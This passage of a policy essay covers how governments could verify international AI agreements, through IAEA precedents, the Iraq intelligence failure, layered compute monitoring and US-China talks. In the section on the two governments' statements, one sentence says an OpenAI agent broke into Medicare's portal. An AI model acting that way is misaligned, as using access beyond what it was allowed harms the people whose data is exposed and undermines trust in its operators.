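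According to IAEA slides on the process, analysts ask whether the information is consistent, whether it gives a complete picture of the state's present and planned nuclear programme, and whether there is enough of it to support a conclusion. The agency can therefore admit when it does not have enough information to reach one.

*IAEA Safeguards*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American specialists, describes how the agency reaches a conclusion. A state evaluation group assesses everything known about its country and writes a report. The director of the division responsible for that country must approve the findings. A committee in the safeguards department discusses them and makes recommendations to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states.

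The group also works out each route the country could take to get material for a bomb, and looks for signs of every step. Suppose the country has a declared uranium-processing plant and a declared research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract plutonium at another secret site. Ordinary accounting and inspection could reveal the diversion and the misuse of the reactor. To find the secret sites, analysts might take environmental samples at research centres and read what the country's scientists publish. The analysts do not try to judge whether the government intends to take this route.

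According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" if it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. It can draw this "broader conclusion" only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. For other states with ordinary safeguards agreements, it can say at most that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

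The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating 63 more that had accepted the same inspections, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running. The conclusion also allows the agency to adjust, and sometimes reduce, its inspections of declared material. Reducing inspections saves money, but it gives inspectors fewer chances to discover the mistake if the conclusion is wrong.

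Even the broader conclusion means only that the agency looked and found nothing. After the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme, the agency conceded in its statement for 1991 that violations could occur "without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared sites. Hibbs and colleagues note that a 2002 agency document described all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty, and suggest that the agency repeat this in its annual reports. They also want to know how the agency measures its performance in looking for undeclared activities. For declared plants, it has long set a target probability of detecting a diversion within a given time.

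In 2012 several governments complained that the agency had not clearly explained how it tailored inspections to each state. Some feared that its use of outside information could lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions. The director general published two explanations, and in 2015 the member states called on the agency to consult each state about the plan for inspecting it. An AI inspectorate that relied on tips from American or Chinese intelligence could expect similar complaints of bias.

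### When the agency cannot reach a conclusion

An incomplete check does not prove that a state has broken the rules. For 2025 the agency drew no conclusion about the material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities. It also withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine because the war prevented it from checking some material, although it found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

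In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The vehicles might have belonged to repair crews, or somebody might have been moving the uranium. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), it asked for access to find out. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and repeated its position that normal inspections were impracticable.

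The board had already found Iran in breach in June 2025, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. Otherwise, a state with something to hide would do best to keep inspectors out.

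On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action there, voted against. Together with Iran, they said the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The technical facts were hardly in dispute, since Iran openly refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The governments disagreed about whether that refusal was a breach and what should follow.

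### Six layers of evidence about AI

Baker and colleagues divide the monitoring of large-scale AI into four tasks. A verifier has to check that declared computing jobs took place as described, that the resulting models and data comply with the rules, that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that there are no hidden clusters.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If a verifier would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a sensible cheat would hide a cluster and have an 80 per cent chance of success. Better tests of declared models would not reduce that chance.

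They therefore propose six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Earlier sections described most of the methods. The table shows what each layer depends on.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | A flaw in the chip, or a manufacturer that helps the cheat |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Connections that the taps do not cover |
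| Power meters and other sensors | Physical readings, checked by repeating parts of declared jobs | A job small enough to fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Staff who contradict one another or let something slip | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Recruited sources, intercepts and hacking | Good counter-intelligence |

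Satellite images and financial audits are only supplements in this scheme, because each covers too little or is too easy to evade.

The layers are most useful if they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's security does not affect a power meter, and an engineer can still talk to an inspector if both the chip's security and the meter fail. People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and becomes known to many people in the company.

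Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which leaves room for overlap, so a cautious government would count them as fewer than six independent checks. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the same employees, and a government that can assemble a small, loyal team of convincing liars may defeat both. Analysis of network taps and power readings may use the same trusted computers. Chips that refuse to run forbidden jobs would help only after somebody had found the chip factories and the older clusters by other means.

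### A worked example

The figures in this example are only an illustration, since nobody has measured such rates for a real AI monitoring system.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that another country has a large hidden cluster. If the cluster exists, satellite images have a 60 per cent chance of revealing it, chip records 40 per cent and informants 30 per cent. Each of these three sources has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when there is no cluster. The sources are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

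Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the new chance of a cluster:

(0.05 × A) ÷ (0.05 × A + 0.95 × B)

A is the probability of getting these particular reports if the cluster exists, and B is the probability of getting them if it does not.

If none of the three sources shows a sign of the cluster, A is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168, because each source must miss it. B is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857. The result is 0.0084 ÷ (0.0084 + 0.8145), or about 1 per cent.

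If the satellite images raise an alarm and the other two sources do not, A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252 and B is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. The result is 0.0126 ÷ (0.0126 + 0.0429), or about 23 per cent.

The results change if the chip analysts and the informants had both seen the satellite images and repeated what they showed. The government then has three reports but only one source, with a 60 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

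| Reports | If the sources are independent | If they are really one source |
|---|---|---|
| All silent | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Satellite alarm, others silent | 23% | Cannot happen |
| All raise an alarm | 97% | 39% |

Hidden overlap between sources is most misleading when they all seem to agree. A government that wrongly believes its three alarms are independent would be almost certain of a violation, even though the country is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

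An alarm from the satellites alone is a poor basis for an accusation, because the accusation would have only a 23 per cent chance of being right. Each check of an innocent country also has about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.857) of producing an alarm from at least one source, so if the government checked 20 such countries every year, it could expect false alarms about nearly three of them.

But a rise from 5 to 23 per cent is a good reason to look more closely. If an inspection had an 80 per cent chance of finding a real cluster and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a positive result would raise the probability to about 82 per cent and a negative one would lower it to about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous signs in rising order of severity: the verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand closer monitoring of it, demand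 a temporary halt to the computing, or impose a partial penalty.

The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate, which does not come from the sensors, so two analysts could agree on the evidence, reason correctly and still reach different results. Given a satellite alarm and no alarm from the other sensors, an analyst who began at 1 per cent would end at about 5 per cent, and one who began at 20 per cent would end at about 58 per cent.

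### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles apart from a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

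When inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the intelligence agencies lost their best source and came to rely heavily on defectors, satellite images and reports from foreign services. Some of these sources looked more independent than they were.

When Secretary of State Colin Powell described Iraq's mobile germ laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003, he cited four human sources. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that nearly all the information came from one of them, the defector Curveball. German intelligence had interviewed him and passed on written reports, but the CIA could not question him until 2004. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had identified another of the four as a fabricator before Powell's speech, but his claims continued to circulate.

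Analysts could check Curveball's story against satellite images, which showed a wall where he said lorries drove in and out of a building. According to the commission, they set this evidence aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up the wall to deceive them.

Reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger had a similar weakness. They came to Washington through a foreign intelligence service, and the CIA later concluded that the original reports were based on forged documents. The case for renewed chemical weapons production relied on satellite images of a type of tanker lorry that analysts associated with chemical weapons. Analysts saw more activity around these lorries in 2002, but the commission pointed out that the satellites had also started taking more pictures. A government that buys more images of Chinese data centres could make the same mistake and conclude that construction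 has increased because it is looking more often.

In some cases an independent opinion was available but did not prevail. For example, when Iraq tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were probably for something else.

UN inspectors led by Hans Blix returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing in March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no evidence that Iraq had resumed its chemical or biological weapons programmes. Blix told the Security Council that February that Iraqi documents left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He said "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but did not rule out the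 possibility.

The IAEA was more definite. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His inspectors had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and had established that the Niger documents were not authentic.

A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the October assessment's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. It criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. In Britain, Lord Butler's review of the same year found that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than it justified. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though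 it said the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism.

The analysts had good reason to start with a high estimate, because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors for years. Their greater mistake was to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. In the worked example, this amounts to assuming that a source would detect a real cluster only 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. If the source then finds nothing, the estimate does not change, however many inspections take place. Before an inspection starts, a government should therefore write down how likely the inspection is to detect a violation if there is one, and accept the result if it finds nothing.

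### How much doubt is acceptable

Even if the evidence is sound and everyone agrees that there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden cluster, someone still has to decide whether that is low enough. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that the quality of monitoring alone does not settle such questions. As Daley summarises the argument, technical evidence narrows the choice, because scientists can measure instruments' detection limits and false-alarm rates. Politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as both sides did in the 1963 dispute over inspections.

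Whether to act on a 23 per cent chance of a violation is partly a political judgement. The odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the country is innocent, so acting makes sense only if ignoring a real cluster would be more than 3.4 times as bad as acting against an innocent country. Two governments can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to act. One that expects AI to decide the next war might think ignoring a real cluster is 100 times as bad, while one that values trade with the accused country might think the two errors are equally bad.

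American officials who defended the SALT agreements in the 1970s described the standard as "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration insisted on "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms control advisers, told senators that "effective" meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. His definition accepted that small violations might go unnoticed. It also didn't specify what counts as militarily significant, which is very hard to say for an AI training run.

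Politicians can also use real uncertainty for their own purposes. Daley gives the example of decoupling, or muffling a nuclear test in a large cavity. How well it works depends on the geology, the construction of the cavity and whether the tester can contain the radioactivity. Opponents of a test ban could assume that everything would go right for the cheat, while supporters could stress how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

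Negotiators would face the same kind of choice over a compute threshold. They would have to decide what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly. They would also need a rule for adding up the parts of a run that a developer had split across several companies or countries.

### Does more monitoring lead to more distrust?

In August 2026 Daley argued that these difficulties make one another worse. He illustrated this with a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Larger runs would be legal only if the developer declared them and allowed monitoring.

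National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical body under joint control would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

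The agreement is meant to provide warning and would not stop either country from building more powerful models. Warning is worth having if both sides expect the race to continue and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to join, because warning would help its rival catch up. Daley assumes that both governments want the agreement and asks what could still go wrong.

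The problem starts with the host's fear of spying, which Coe and Vaynman also consider the main obstacle to arms control. A rival could combine a laboratory's compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out when the next model is due, or store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The host therefore restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The rival's politicians and security officials cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the host's fear of spying.

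On this view, better technology can make agreement harder, because software that is better at finding a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. The host therefore has more reason to withhold that data.

One of Daley's two main proposed remedies is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal. Designers would test how much information leaks when a monitor asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the data, and give the host a record of how the monitors handled it.

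The other is to test the doubts before they are used for political ends. Experts would agree on which kinds of cheating to consider, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat the tests and publish the results with their margins of error. Sensitive tests would go to a panel that both sides trusted, which would publish its conclusions but keep the methods secret. If a senator then claimed that China could hide a training run in some particular way, others could check the claim against a measured detection rate.

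He also wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, as well as consequences that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or loss of access to the other country's market. He says these measures would slow the cycle but not stop it.

This seems right for filterability, which protects only the information that passes through agreed channels. A rival's intelligence agencies will keep collecting information through other channels. A monitor that receives only a yes-or-no answer also learns little about why a check failed, so it could demand more detail after every failure.

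Joint testing before an agreement has a discouraging record of settling doubts about verification. The 1996 test-ban treaty followed two decades of joint seismic research, but the US Senate rejected it three years later, and opponents cited doubts about verification among their main reasons. Shared testing can improve a monitoring system without persuading people who oppose the agreement for other reasons.

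Graduated consequences look more promising, because they suit the evidence that monitors will usually have. A 23 per cent chance of a violation is far too low to justify sanctions but high enough to justify an extra inspection. If the agreement made such inspections routine, the monitor could ask for one without accusing anyone, and the host would lose less by agreeing.

Independent sources could weaken the cycle further by reducing the doubt that restricted access creates. Suppose the host in the worked example withholds most of its chip records, so that their chance of revealing a hidden cluster falls from 40 to 10 per cent. If none of the three sources reveals a cluster, the chance that one exists rises only from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, because satellites and informants do not need the host's permission. If chip records were the only source, it would rise from 3.2 to 4.7 per cent, close to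 the government's initial estimate of 5 per cent. A verifier with several independent sources can therefore give up some of the most intrusive access with little loss of confidence in its findings.

The cycle can also run the other way when both sides have to open their own sites. In the INF talks, the American officials demanding access settled for a lower standard of proof because they feared spying and had secrets of their own to protect. American and Chinese AI companies both have such secrets. But a government that thought a single hidden training run could give its rival a permanent advantage might refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of one, and none of Daley's remedies would change its mind.

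## Who would do the monitoring: national agencies, pairs of states or an international inspectorate

Who collects the evidence affects what a government can learn and who else will believe it. A spy agency can collect evidence without the host's permission but can rarely show it to others. Inspectors from a rival state or an international body need that permission, and the host knows what they have seen.

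| | National agencies | Two states checking each other | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever they can photograph, intercept or learn from a source | Agreed sites in both countries | Agreed sites in every member state |
| Credibility | Low abroad, because sources stay secret | High between the two; others have to trust them | Potentially the highest, if no great power controls it |
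| Cost | One state pays and can build on existing services | Two states share the cost of new equipment | Many states share the cost of a permanent staff |
| Speed | Can start now | Needs a negotiation between two governments | Probably takes years to set up |
| Main risk of abuse | Theft, sabotage or slanted findings | Spying during inspections, or a private bargain | Leaks to many members, or political pressure on findings |

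### What one country could do alone

Proposals that the think tank IFP published in August 2026 show how extensively a powerful state could monitor foreign AI development without anyone's agreement. IFP wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to collect information from Chinese laboratories' computer systems, the companies that service them and the people who run the industry. The White House would order this in a classified memorandum.

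IFP separately recommends that intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it, drawing on intercepts, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. It argues that checking declared data centres is worth little if the other side has a large undeclared one. It adds that governments may want a deal before network taps and secure chips are ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

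IFP compares this to the way American agencies track nuclear material to support IAEA investigations. But when a national agency tells the IAEA about a suspected secret nuclear site, the IAEA can ask to inspect it. Nobody has the right to follow up a tip about a hidden Chinese cluster, so other governments would have to rely on Washington's account, as they did with Cosmos 2553.

National collection is also easy to abuse. An agency that broke into a laboratory's computers to check a safety promise could copy or damage the model, and the laboratory could not tell which of the three it intended. Laboratories can take countermeasures. IFP wants American agencies to help companies track and mislead industrial spies. If Chinese laboratories did the same, American analysts would have to work out which of the documents they had stolen were fake.

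A government also needs people who can interpret the intelligence its spies collect. IFP would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and let it place some of those staff inside American AI companies. That annual budget is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### States without large intelligence services

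Most governments cannot monitor foreign AI development on a useful scale. They can buy satellite images and test models with published weights, but they would learn little about a closed laboratory from either.

Some of them have a different advantage because the chips are on their territory. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, Thai authorities were better placed than American ones to find out, because a host government can pass a law requiring cloud companies to hand over customer records and admit inspectors. It could make this a condition of a building permit or a grid connection. Cloud companies might then move to a more lenient neighbour, so hosts would do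 better to agree on the same conditions.

Small states can also share the work. Several countries with their own AI institutes already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose members could, for instance, divide up the testing of new models. IFP wants the network to develop common verification methods with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's. In July the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for all 193 member states. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), an independent scientific panel prepared its first report for the meeting. The panel offers governments an assessment that does not come from Washington or Beijing, though neither it nor the Global Dialogue carries out inspections.

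Australia faced a different difficulty in September. It shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, but its spies are unlikely to recruit sources inside an American company. The regulator it now plans would rely on OpenAI having Australian customers and knowing it could lose money there. That gives Australia some influence even over models that OpenAI uses only internally.

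### What Washington and Beijing have said and written down

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

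In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and again in Shenzhen in November. The American record of the September summit, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", the term Trump prefers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the fact sheet with the Chinese government's account. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a remark by Trump and China's account of the November meeting, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports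 Bessent's account.

| Meeting | In official accounts | In spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| September | United States: a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China: the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and "AI must be kept under human control" | Bessent, before the summit: moving "from opaque to more transparency" is very important |
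| November | China: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: the two sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Bessent: they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions |

None of this lets either country check on the other. Neither government has published verification terms for the guardrails, and Trump gave no details of what they would be. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. The published wording would not oblige Washington to use the channel if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese health database, as OpenAI's agent broke into Medicare's portal.

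The military understanding is known only from Bessent's description. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent also described it in two ways in the same interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, and the second might not. Written terms would settle the scope, but an outsider would still struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved what the AI suggested.

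Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Lonergan concludes that the September measures are not arms control, since they restrain neither country and have no verification or enforcement. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. By that standard, the channel could be useful during a crisis even if it never reveals a hidden data centre. Whether it leads to more depends partly on staffing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two governments could end up with "a channel rather than a process" if they lack agencies that can evaluate models.

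### How two rivals could check each other

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify AI commitments. The paper first turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

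Suppose both countries promised that their companies would test every frontier model for hacking ability before release. The checkable claim would have to specify the tests, the model version and the deadline. For oversight, an auditor could watch the tests. For proof, the company could provide a cryptographic record showing that it tested the same model it released. The infrastructure could be chips or data-centre equipment that both sides trust to produce such records.

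Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. Their paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that specialists from both sides can agree on how to frame the problem. The seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts began at roughly the same point in 1976.

Some Chinese specialists are also arguing publicly for outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong favours replicable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of what a model did. Dong argues that the developer need not be the only one to hold these records, because cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. IFP wants something similar, although its main reason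 for supporting more research is to give American negotiators better options.

IFP would use the official dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the United States and China might accept, and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. It also proposes a contest in which teams, possibly including national AI institutes, would each run a small computing cluster of less than about a megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved someone else had cheated. If American and Chinese teams both took part, each government would see for itself which methods failed.

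A working system would cost much more than a contest. Harack and colleagues' design needs a neutral data centre that both states trust. IFP cites RAND estimates that a data centre secure enough to protect American model weights from foreign spies would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a large one. A neutral centre would serve a different purpose but need similar protection, and two rival governments would have to supervise its construction. Even so, these sums are modest for either country.

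Two states can agree on monitoring faster than two hundred can, and a state that obstructs the other's inspectors can lose access to the other's sites. But monitoring between two states depends on their relationship. New START inspections were suspended during the pandemic and never resumed, and the war in Ukraine ended any real chance that they would.

Argentina and Brazil set up a more durable form of mutual inspection in 1991, when they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Later that year they also agreed to IAEA inspections, which gave the rest of the world a way to check that the two countries were not hiding each other's violations. An American-Chinese system would need a similar outside check to convince third countries. But Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier when they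 set up the agency, and neither had nuclear weapons.

### What 99 compliance mechanisms suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to look for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They sorted inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those who work for an organisation the treaty creates, and those who belong to an existing organisation.

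In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used an organisation's inspectors in 4.9 per cent. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, since mutual visits are harder to arrange among hundreds of states than between two. If all 193 UN members inspected each other, there would be 18,528 pairs to organise. They add that other states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

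They see this as strong precedent for an institutional AI inspectorate. The figures only partly support that, because more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use an inspectorate. The percentages also show what negotiators chose, not how well it worked. And because the treaties average three mechanisms each, the 99 mechanisms in the database amount to fewer than 99 independent cases.

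The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's national technical means (its satellites and sensors) and seven that ban concealment, all in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect some AI monitoring to stay in national hands, so they want a multilateral treaty to protect it. Such a treaty would be less novel than they think, and negotiators could borrow wording from two earlier ones. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, forbids both interference and concealment, and the 1996 test-ban treaty also forbids interference.

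Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from a rival state did. A permanent organisation can run cameras, seals and sensors for decades, whereas visiting teams leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring to verify AI development, with inspections as a backstop. Remote monitoring of AI would be more intrusive than the test-ban network, though, because the most informative instruments have to be inside the data centre.

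They also identify two problems that nuclear and chemical inspectorates did not face to the same degree. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $50 million to $300 million a year at the industry's rates, compared with $8 million to $13 million at present inspectorate rates. Many tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals, do not need people paid at the industry's rates, but judging whether a training log has been falsified probably does. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which already drives away experienced people.

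The other problem is that AI may change faster than inspection rules can be updated. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. The Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's inspection powers, came in 1997, six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In six years, AI would go through three to twelve cycles.

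### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. This agency would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a more restrictive plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and halt dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

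An international agency would give countries without frontier laboratories findings from inspectors who answered to them too, instead of leaving them to rely on what Washington or Beijing chose to share. Companies might prefer one set of inspectors to a different set from each government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to document and report what their systems can do, but it says self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

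The workload would also be manageable at first. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Epoch AI's survey of large AI data centres covers 99 sites, less than a tenth as many.

The IAEA does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept its inspections only voluntarily and at sites they choose. An AI agency would instead have to concentrate on the two countries strongest in AI. If it found that either had broken the rules, it could report the matter to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

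An international inspectorate would also take time to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, but governments did not sign the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work until 1968. An agency with wide access to laboratories would also hold secrets that many of its members would want. CIA officers served on the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which would give any host country reason to worry about who the inspectors really worked for.

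Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose giving the job to a new organisation based on the OPCW rather than to the IAEA, mainly because chemical inspectors have long experience of working with private industry. It would monitor electricity data, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services and whatever readings companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. This fits an industry of private companies better than the nuclear model does, but it leaves the two vetoes in place.

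A less ambitious agency could start without inspection powers. It could keep the chip registry, publish test methods and train inspectors while the United States and China inspected each other. Other governments would get less from it than from a full inspectorate, but they could set it up sooner.

### Would the leading states ever agree?

Some American officials see little need for mutual monitoring. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". If a lead lets a country defend itself against anything its rival builds, the country would gain little by opening its laboratories and could show the rival how to catch up.

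This argument depends on how long the lead lasts. IFP puts the lead at about eight months and thinks stronger export controls and other measures could extend it to more than two years in the best case. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power, and that the computation needed to train a given model falls at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train the leader's current model about a year later, and a country with a hundredth could do so about two years later.

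A lead therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. Sceptics can reply that two years would be enough if AI systems took over AI research and progress accelerated, and nobody can rule that out. But a government that relies on its lead still has to watch its rival closely to know it is ahead. The sceptics' argument is a reason to refuse inspectors at home, but if anything it strengthens the case for national intelligence.

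Other sceptics think AI is the wrong kind of technology for arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues accept part of this, even though they want an inspectorate. A chemical inspector checks for a banned substance, but an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and honest experts could disagree. IFP adds that a reliable agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It worries that "pacing" AI development, which supporters use to mean slowing the riskiest work, could become a euphemism for pausing it.

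In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker agrees that the problem would be very hard if governments waited until they wanted a treaty, but argues that two kinds of preparation could make it manageable. One is to develop affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. The other is to build an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA's history supports this second kind of preparation, since the agency was able to strengthen its inspections after Iraq partly because it already had inspectors, agreements and a laboratory.

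Baker's argument covers AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it weakens as training gets cheaper. It also does not show that governments would ever have the political will for a treaty. Still, a government that doubts a treaty is coming might pay for the research, because testing equipment costs only tens of millions of dollars and the same work would help companies protect their models.

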